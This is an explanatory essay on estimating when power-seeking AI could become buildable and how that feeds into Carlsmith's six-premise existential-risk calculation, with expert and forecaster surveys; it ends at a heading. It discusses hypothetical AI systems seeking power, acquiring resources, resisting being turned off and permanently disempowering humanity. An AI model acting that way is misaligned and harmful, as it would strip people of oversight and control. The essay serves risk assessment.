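# Estimating when power-seeking AI could be built, and using that uncertainty in risk estimates

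## The timelines premise and its place in the risk argument

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems gain unintended power over people, keep it, and so permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Money, computing power, influence and the ability to keep running help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands the world might seek them whatever its objective is. If its makers did not intend that objective, and enough such systems get enough power, people may be unable to take the power back.

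Nothing of the kind has happened, so there are no past cases to count. People who want a number for the risk therefore tend to split it into steps, put a probability on each step, and multiply. Many of these splits begin in the same place: before anything can go wrong in this way, somebody has to be able to build the systems. The timelines premise is the claim that building them becomes possible, and affordable, by a stated date. ("Timelines" is the field's word for forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability.)

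### Six premises, five of them conditional

Several later estimates reuse an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether six things would all come true by 2070. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
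2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
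6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: it drastically lowers the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach.

The timelines premise comes first, and each later premise assumes that the ones before it have come true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists the timelines premise as a precondition but gives no year, only a "not-too-distant future". That may be enough to decide whether the rest of the argument deserves attention, but estimating a probability requires a date.

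### Why the probabilities multiply

Carlsmith's numbers are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, given as probabilities. A credence can be read as a price. In a May 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI should change over time, Carlsmith wrote that at a credence of 20%, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $20.

The same essay illustrates the multiplication with an example Carlsmith got from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. Supposing there is one, they are 10% sure that it is big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. The 10% is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. It assumes that the waterfall exists, so the calculation must also include the 80% probability that it does.

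With six premises the rule is the same, only longer. Writing "|" for "given":

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The premises need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier premises. An estimator's credence for premise 5 should therefore be the one they would hold in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Someone who instead gives the credence that feels right today, when no such damage has happened, will probably put it too low.

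Carlsmith's values, multiplied one at a time, come out as follows.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become buildable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking with high-impact damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
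| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The two 40% figures lower the total the most. For premise 3, Carlsmith thought a perfectly safe system would be very hard to make, but he was much less sure that this was true of a system that only has to behave safely in the situations it actually encounters. For premise 5, he thought a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six Hurricane Katrinas) was far short of the loss of all human control, and that people would have many chances to respond in between.

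It helps to separate the first factor from the other five. Premises 2 to 6 multiply to 0.079. This is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that APS systems become buildable in time, and the overall risk is the timelines credence multiplied by it. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's other values but puts only 10% on timelines gets a total of 0.8%; one who puts 95% on timelines gets 7.5%. A disagreement about timelines can therefore move the answer almost tenfold, though it can never push the total past 7.9%. (All this supposes that the conditional risk is the same whenever the systems arrive, which is open to doubt.)

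### How far to trust a product of six guesses

Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. As a partial check, he redid the argument with three premises, assigning 65% to timelines, 35% to the difficulty of building safe systems, and 20% to catastrophe given both. The result was 4.6%, close to the original figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

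The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power, or someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. A complete calculation includes both the case where all the premises are true and the cases where at least one is false. In a made-up example from Carlsmith's 2023 essay, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart" and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. The total is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%, with two percentage points coming from the case where the model is not "scary smart". The 2021 argument counts the risk from cases with a false premise as zero, so its 5% estimate is a lower bound. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to make up for this.

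Lifland's deeper objection, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, was that the argument lists conditions for disaster, when the harder task may be to reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. Listing conditions for disaster makes safety the default, because the failure of any one condition is enough to secure it. Disaster would be the default if the argument instead listed conditions for lasting safety. Carlsmith had tried wording the argument positively, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but he did so by negating the same premises, which does not meet the objection.

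Carlsmith's overall risk estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end values for the premises. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Where the 65% came from

For the timelines premise there is no derivation to check. Carlsmith described the 65% as his own subjective forecast of the course of AI progress, and did not set out the reasoning behind it. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which he announced the work, describes its views as personal and "rough, unstable", and not those of Open Philanthropy as an institution. He did name the evidence that he had in mind:

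- Studies by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also cited work by David Roodman on the long-run course of economic output and by Tom Davidson on what to expect before looking at detailed evidence.
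- Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In mid-April 2021 the median forecaster there put 54% on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and the median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks) was 2038.
- A 2017 survey of AI experts. Their median probability that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the form of the question. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year it was 3% or 10%.

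None of these figures is about APS systems, so each must be adjusted. Carlsmith deliberately set his capability bar lower than AGI, and included systems that might not be very threatening by themselves, which is a reason to go higher than an AGI forecast, but he also required that the system plan and understand power, which is a reason to go lower. Taken at face value, the Metaculus figure suggests a probability above 65% by 2070, since the forecasters already gave 54% by 2040. The survey suggests a lower one, but the experts gave very different answers to questions that sound nearly the same, and Carlsmith thought their specific numbers deserved little weight. Given these sources, 65% is a reasonable estimate, though 55% or 80% would have been reasonable too.

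Carlsmith was firmer about how low the estimate could reasonably go. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". Someone at 5% is 95% sure that nearly fifty years of research will not produce these systems. That is a strong claim, and the difficulty of forecasting does not support it, even though a low probability can look like modesty about a hard question. The argument is a reason not to dismiss the possibility casually, but it leaves any probability between 10% and 90% open.

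All of this evidence dates from April 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 65% is still useful as an example of how someone weighed the sources, but an estimator should not use it as a current figure. Carlsmith invited readers to use their own number or choose a different milestone.

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The evidence had little to do with the choice. His main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive, but a later end date would raise both the 65% and the 5%.

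### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new values for the six premises, but at least one of the later premises must have gone up, because with the old conditional risk of 7.9%, even complete certainty about timelines would have produced a total of only 7.9%. If the probability of the timelines premise stayed at 65%, the conditional risk had to rise to more than 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%, roughly twice the old value.

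In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained why he revised his estimate. Soon after releasing the report, he noticed that his estimates of 65% for the timelines premise and 5% for the overall risk implied about 92% confidence that things would go fine once such systems were possible. He expected to be more frightened than that if he faced machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. So the correction was to the conditional risk, and it came from imagining the timelines premise as true. In November 2025, Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He again gave no premise values, and this time no end date, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier two.

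### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single number such as 65% leaves out, among other things, a forecaster's uncertainty about when the systems will arrive. The forecaster should have a probability distribution over arrival dates, with some probability on each possible year and some on never. The 65% is the share that falls in the period ending in 2070. Two people can agree on 65% and still disagree about much of what matters for planning, if one expects the systems in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s.

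The other is disagreement between forecasters. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reported that a panel of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, put 80% on the timelines premise, compared with his own 65%. Other reviewers were much further apart. An average can hide this disagreement. If ten forecasters all give 50%, they agree that the evidence leaves the question open, and only better evidence about AI would help. If five give 1% and five give 99%, the average is still 50%, but nobody in the group believes it, and half of them are badly wrong. It is then worth finding out what each side knows, or whether the two sides have the same event in mind.

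In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) adopted Carlsmith's division into steps and argued for stating uncertainty explicitly as probability distributions. That is good advice, provided that it is clear what each distribution describes. A distribution over years records what one person thinks about arrival dates, while a distribution over probabilities can record how much experts disagree, and mistaking one for the other will give a wrong answer.

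The order of the steps in the estimate matters because early mistakes carry into later steps. The estimator first has to define the event and the end date clearly enough that two people who give different numbers actually disagree. The next step is to gather evidence, by asking experts and by extrapolating from trends and base rates, and to convert uncertain dates into a probability that the event happens by the end date. If the experts are far apart, the estimator has to decide how to represent that disagreement before combining their views. The result can then go into the overall risk estimate, with a check on whether the later premises would change if the systems came sooner or later. Because AI keeps advancing, the estimate needs regular revision until the question becomes whether people can already build APS systems.

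## Defining what must become buildable, and by when

Anyone who wants to check or replace Carlsmith's 65% has to know what counts as an APS system and what counts as being able to build one.

### The three parts of the definition

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system if they automate the tasks almost completely. A program that helps a chemist design experiments does not qualify, even if it saves a lot of time.

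Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of an objective, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then makes the trip. A machine qualifies, whatever algorithm it uses, if it is similar enough to a planner that treating it as one gives good predictions of its behaviour. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, qualifies, as does MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith was undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because he could not tell whether its long and flexible strategies came from anything like weighing distant consequences.

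A system does not qualify just because it can write out a plan. Given the opening words of a document about an excellent business plan, a language model such as GPT-3 may well produce one, but it is not using that plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith allowed that such a model might do something like planning while it generates text, and that the text alone might not reveal this. The definition is otherwise broad enough that it may include a system that can only answer questions, or one that plans only when it has a task and has no lasting goals of its own.

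To have strategic awareness, a planner needs a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. It must also use that model when it plans. As a rough test of the model, the system should be able to work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lack it too. A chatbot that can explain how power works but does not use that knowledge when choosing what to do also falls short.

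All three parts leave room for interpretation. Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and one superforecaster gave a separate set of answers for each of two readings of the term. In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which produced Martin, Chrisman and Englander's model, held a workshop where participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" was too vague. They wanted to break it down into measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda, but disagreed about which mattered most. Carlsmith had accepted the imprecision, partly because the skills that bring power can change quickly as society and technology change.

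Carlsmith also deliberately set a low capability threshold. A threshold is necessary for danger if the danger cannot arise until AI crosses it, and sufficient if crossing it is enough to create the danger. He had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both, and he doubted that one exists, so he chose one closer to necessary. The low threshold raises the credence in the timelines premise, but it should also lower the risk conditional on that premise. Someone who imagines a superintelligence when estimating the first premise, and only a skilled hacker when estimating the fifth, will underestimate both.

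The threshold is close to necessary only for catastrophes caused by power-seeking. The workshop participants pointed out that a system with advanced capabilities but little planning or awareness might still take a single very dangerous action, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon. Anyone estimating all risk from AI would have to count that case separately.

### Possible, affordable, built, deployed

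People often run together four events that can happen decades apart:

- An APS system is possible in principle. No law of nature rules it out. This has no date, because it was as true or false in 1950 as it is now.
- An APS system is affordable to build. Somebody knows how to make one, and some organisation could pay for it.
- Somebody has built one, perhaps without telling anyone.
- Somebody has deployed one, so that it acts in the world.

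The timelines premise is about the second event. Carlsmith addresses building and deployment later, in his second premise, on the incentives to build and deploy APS systems, and his fourth, on what deployed systems do. His estimates imply a 13% chance (0.65 × 0.20) that people could build APS systems by 2070 but would have no strong incentive to do so.

Confusing these events leads to double counting. Suppose a forecaster agrees with Carlsmith about everything but reads the first premise as "somebody builds an APS system". They might lower his 65% estimate to 52% to allow for weak incentives. If they then multiply by 80% for incentives, as the argument requires, they apply the same discount twice and get an overall risk of 4.1% instead of 5.1%.

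Survey designers have tried to prevent this kind of confusion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when AI could do various tasks. They told respondents to call a task feasible if a top lab could have AI performing it within a year of setting out to do so, whether or not any lab would try. For the broadest questions the instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption," but it may not have worked. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The two events are close to identical, and one of several explanations Grace and colleagues offered is that some respondents were thinking about adoption when they answered the question about occupations.

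Carlsmith also did not say what price counts as "financially feasible", so a system that only a large government could afford might or might not qualify. He did not require an APS system to be cheaper than the people it could replace, which makes his cost condition easier to meet than the survey's, because an army or an intelligence agency might pay far more than a human salary for a system that outperforms every human hacker.

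### APS compared with the usual milestones

Most published forecasts are about some other milestone, and the same name can refer to different ones. "HLMI" can mean high-level or human-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues used it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, also asked some respondents about an easier version, in which machines together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, and AI has to be better than humans at all of them. The median forecast there was 2030. That survey and the one that gave 2047 asked different people about different events, so the 17-year gap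 doesn't measure a change in opinion.

The meaning of "AGI" varies at least as much. Carlsmith noted that some people use it for an ability to learn like a human and others for an ability to perform tasks, while a few seem to mean little more than "the big AI thing". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most exact recent definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

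Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect, with no particular capability specified. Carlsmith avoided the term for that reason. AI that disempowered all of humanity would certainly count as transformative, so a forecast of transformative AI already includes the outcome that the risk argument is supposed to predict.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Which event counts |
|---|---|---|
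| APS, Carlsmith | Beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, plan, and understand power | Possible and affordable to build |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it |
| HLMI, easier version in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Machines able to do it |
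| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, within a cost limit | On sale |
| Transformative AI | Cause a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | The change has happened |

### The dispute over which comes first

APS and HLMI overlap, but machines can qualify as one without the other. Machines that do every task better than people would have advanced capability, since hacking and military strategy are tasks. But they might not be APS systems, because Carlsmith thought it possible that many narrow programs could do the work without any of them planning with an understanding of power. An APS system can also be bad at most tasks, and so fall short of HLMI. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post arguing that AGI is the wrong milestone for existential risk, gives the example of a system that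 is clumsy at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand but can pay or persuade a person to do it.

So the order in which they arrive is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. The workshop's organiser reports that Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI, and perhaps even before AGI. Matthew Barnett expects AGI first and transformative AI later, with APS systems arriving between them or at the same time as transformative AI. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If "AGI" means human-level performance on every task that takes a person less than a minute, it could arrive well before any system can run a long campaign of persuasion. If it also includes every physical job, APS systems could easily come first.

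The workshop participants also thought that people forecast APS less well than AGI. Most available forecasts are about benchmark performance, which suits AGI, and the participants did not see how to adapt them to APS. They worried that forecasters would start from an AGI date and adjust it too little. Many sceptics might accept that AGI is coming but still doubt that it will plan and understand power in the way that APS systems must.

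Chrisman disagreed, replying that AGI is itself badly defined, that AI will never exactly match what most people mean by it, and that catastrophe could become possible without that match. He also thought the concept misses what matters for existential risk. The organiser answered that he had meant AGI as defined in particular forecasts, for example by a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries hard to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

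A Turing test with fixed rules is easier to forecast than APS, because people can agree on whether a machine has passed. But the forecaster must still guess how far a machine that passes is from an APS system, and the final estimate should include the uncertainty in that guess. For estimating risk, it seems better to forecast APS directly, provided that someone defines it more precisely.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes "strategically superhuman" agents as a replacement, meaning agents that are better at real-world strategic action than the best groups of humans. This is closer to a sufficient threshold than APS, and a forecaster should give it a lower probability by any given date. The term is still vague, by the post's own account.

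### What a swapped definition costs

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also answered separate questions about AGI. Their combined forecasts for 2070 were 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI. Carlsmith noted that the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he was not sure the differences justified so large a gap. If AGI always brings APS systems with it, the figures imply a 40% chance of both by 2070, a 40% chance of APS systems without AGI, and a 20% chance of neither. The wording also differs, since the APS question was whether people could build the systems and the AGI question was whether AGI would exist.

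A forecaster who used the AGI figure for the timelines premise but kept Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9% would get an overall risk of 3.2%, rather than the 6.3% that the APS figure gives. The 3.2% is wrong because the 7.9% is conditional on APS systems, not AGI. If all the danger lies in futures with AGI, the risk given AGI is twice the risk given APS systems, or 15.8%, and the overall risk is again 0.40 × 0.158 = 6.3%. Either milestone works, as long as the later premises are about the same one.

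The differences were even wider in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, defined as a single system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year.

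Careless answers probably explain some of this gap. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and its respondents gave the same burst of growth a 3% chance by 2100, even though it can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. But carelessness seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from at least 50% to 13%. All these answers are also several years old, so they are better evidence about the effect of definitions than about when to expect AI now.

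### How the end date changes the answer

The same superforecasters who gave 40% to AGI by 2070 gave 12% to AGI by 2043 and 60% to AGI by 2100. With a conditional risk of 7.9%, the overall risk would be 0.9% using the 2043 date, 3.2% using 2070 and 4.7% using 2100. These differences come only from the choice of date.

More recent forecasts put more of the probability early. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that they will, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The probability to take from this panel therefore depends on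 the planning period, and is around 20% for the next fifteen years and 80% for the century.

Which date to use depends on the decision. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that planning should focus on the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. That point could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI or the world economy starts doubling every four years. If he is right, a forecast tied to deployment or economic growth may give a date that is too late to act on.

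The timelines premise and the catastrophe can also have different end dates. In Carlsmith's argument both must happen by 2070, so systems that become buildable in 2069 have almost no time to cause a catastrophe that counts. The superforecasters' extra questions avoided this problem by assuming AGI by 2070 and counting any catastrophe up to 2200. The wording of a deadline can also be ambiguous. "By 2070" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last, and that one-year difference matters little for 2070 but would matter a lot for a near date such as 2028.

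### Writing a question that someone could settle

Before anyone gives a number, the question needs four things.

- A threshold. It should state which tasks count, how well the system must do them, how many of them it must do, and at what cost.
- Evidence that would settle it. A working system proves that people can build one, but the absence of a system proves little, since everyone able to build it may have decided not to. Carlsmith also allowed that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning. Some forecasters tie the question to behaviour instead. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has a milestone for the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI coders. A vote by a panel is another way, although the forecast then becomes partly a forecast of the panel's opinions.
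- An end date, with the day and month. It helps to ask about several dates at once.
- Assumptions about regulation and disruption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that science continues without major disruption. Carlsmith's premise contains no such assumption, so a forecaster has to put the disruption back in. If the credence is 70% without a disruption and 20% with one, and a disruption has a 10% chance, the result is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 65%.

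One version of the timelines premise that meets these conditions is the following.

The claim to be forecast is that by 31 December 2070, at least one company or government could build a system, or a group of systems working together, that meets three conditions. It could do so within a year of deciding to, for no more than the largest AI developer then spends on computing in a year. First, the system does nearly all the work in at least two of these fields without human help, and does it better than the best specialists: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Second, it chooses its actions in that work by predicting how they will affect an objective. Third, its predictions draw on a model of the world that covers the effects of gaining and losing power about as well as an informed person could describe them. The claim can still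 be true if a law forbids building a system that people already know how to build. It is false if a war, a research ban or a chip shortage keeps everyone from learning how to build the system or from affording it. In 2071, a panel of seven people, whom the forecasters chose in advance, examines both public and unreleased systems and decides by majority vote whether the claim was true.

The spending limit and the requirement of two fields are arbitrary. Carlsmith wrote only of "some set of tasks", which might let a single field count, and whether the systems of 2026 already qualify could depend on how many fields the definition requires. A forecaster can require one field or three instead, but should expect the probability to change.

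## Asking experts: survey designs, results and known faults

The quickest way to get a number for the timelines premise is to ask AI experts or good forecasters. But the large surveys are about AGI or HLMI, not APS systems. Their results also depend on who answered, how the question was worded and how the organisers combined the answers.

### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its first results, describes the panel's three groups, which at launch in 2025 were over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or policy specialists, and the rest were computer scientists or people in the AI industry.

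The eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, produced the expert forecast discussed above of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it comes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The question compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI tools make people better at their jobs. A footnote to the announcement gives a harder definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This difference leaves some doubt about what the 2050 date refers to.

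The experts' range, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065, describes how unsure the typical expert is, not how far the experts disagree. On some questions they disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives an example from the panel's 2025 answers. One quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. (These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.)

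Members of the public expect slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. The institute asked all three groups when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The best evidence of change since 2025 is a question that the panel answered in both the first and eighth waves. It uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two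 groups roughly halved in nine months. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. These answers are only a rough guide to AGI dates, because AI could affect society as much as electricity did without meeting anybody's definition of AGI.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. By the second half of 2026, about 1,900 of them had answered Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Their combined median was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, the question's definition of such a system has four parts: a Turing test, a robotics task, a set of exam questions (MMLU) and a set of programming problems (APPS).

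*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI and which a system would not need for remote office work or scientific research. It also argues that the definition is too loose, because a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. The ability to carry out long projects matters more for the timelines premise, since an APS system has to plan.

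The Metaculus median also moves a lot. In 2020 it was about fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Around the start of 2025 it was April 2030. By October 2025 the median on Barnett's question had moved to October 2033, and it has since moved about three years earlier. Anyone who quotes the figure should give the month it was read, because the same page has shown both 2030 and 2033 within two years.

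Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance by October 2036, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about 20% by 2039. The definitions explain some of this gap, since passing four tests is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. The two groups also consist of different people, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

Respondents to a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence seem more sceptical. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. The 76% cannot be turned into a date, because a researcher who doubts current approaches may still expect somebody to find a better method within ten years.

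### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of comparable answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reused almost all of the 2016 questions, and for both surveys the group contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major conferences. In 2022, 738 people responded, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023 the group added four publication venues, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%.

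Each respondent saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for the automation of every occupation. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. Over those fourteen months, the date for automating all occupations moved by forty-eight years. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The wider sample in 2023 does not seem to explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

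Forecasts about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had their forecast dates move earlier and 11 had them move later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents seem to have revised their general view of the future far more than their expectations for any single skill. This is a reason to be wary of the HLMI dates, which depend on that general view.

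*Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey conducted in 2019, had already shown how unstable individual opinions are. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060 for HLMI, so the field's overall view seemed unchanged since 2016. But the combined forecast of people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, which put HLMI further away than before despite three more years of AI progress.

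AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems.

### How wording changes the answer

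Researchers can ask experts when an event will happen by naming years and asking for the probability that it happens by each, or by naming probabilities and asking for the years. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers. For example, if they answer "50%" when asked about 20 years, they should answer "20 years" when asked about 50%.

Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents between the two forms. One half gave probabilities for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave years for set probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

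So asking people from the same population about the same event in different words changed their forecasts more than everything that happened in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Naming the years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. It isn't clear why. Perhaps people who see a list that runs to 50 years take 50 years to be a reasonable wait, or perhaps they are reluctant to give a high probability to anything so strange. The shift towards earlier dates was still real, since even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37.

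The table shows a much larger effect. In all three surveys, the date for all occupations was more than sixty years after the date for all tasks, though the two events are nearly the same. Respondents may have confused feasibility with adoption, which could explain the gap, but the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date.

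80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as priest, that people would keep doing even if machines were better at every task. The definitions told them to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, but they may have overlooked this. They may also not have thought very hard, in which case neither date deserves much trust, and it would be a mistake to keep 2047 because it sounds more sensible and discard 2116.

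Grace and colleagues also used an indirect method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, although the method assumes steady progress and each projection covers only one area of AI.

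Wording matters even more for small probabilities. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw example odds for rare events. This problem is much smaller for the timelines premise, because few people now give it a probability close to zero.

### How three answers become a curve

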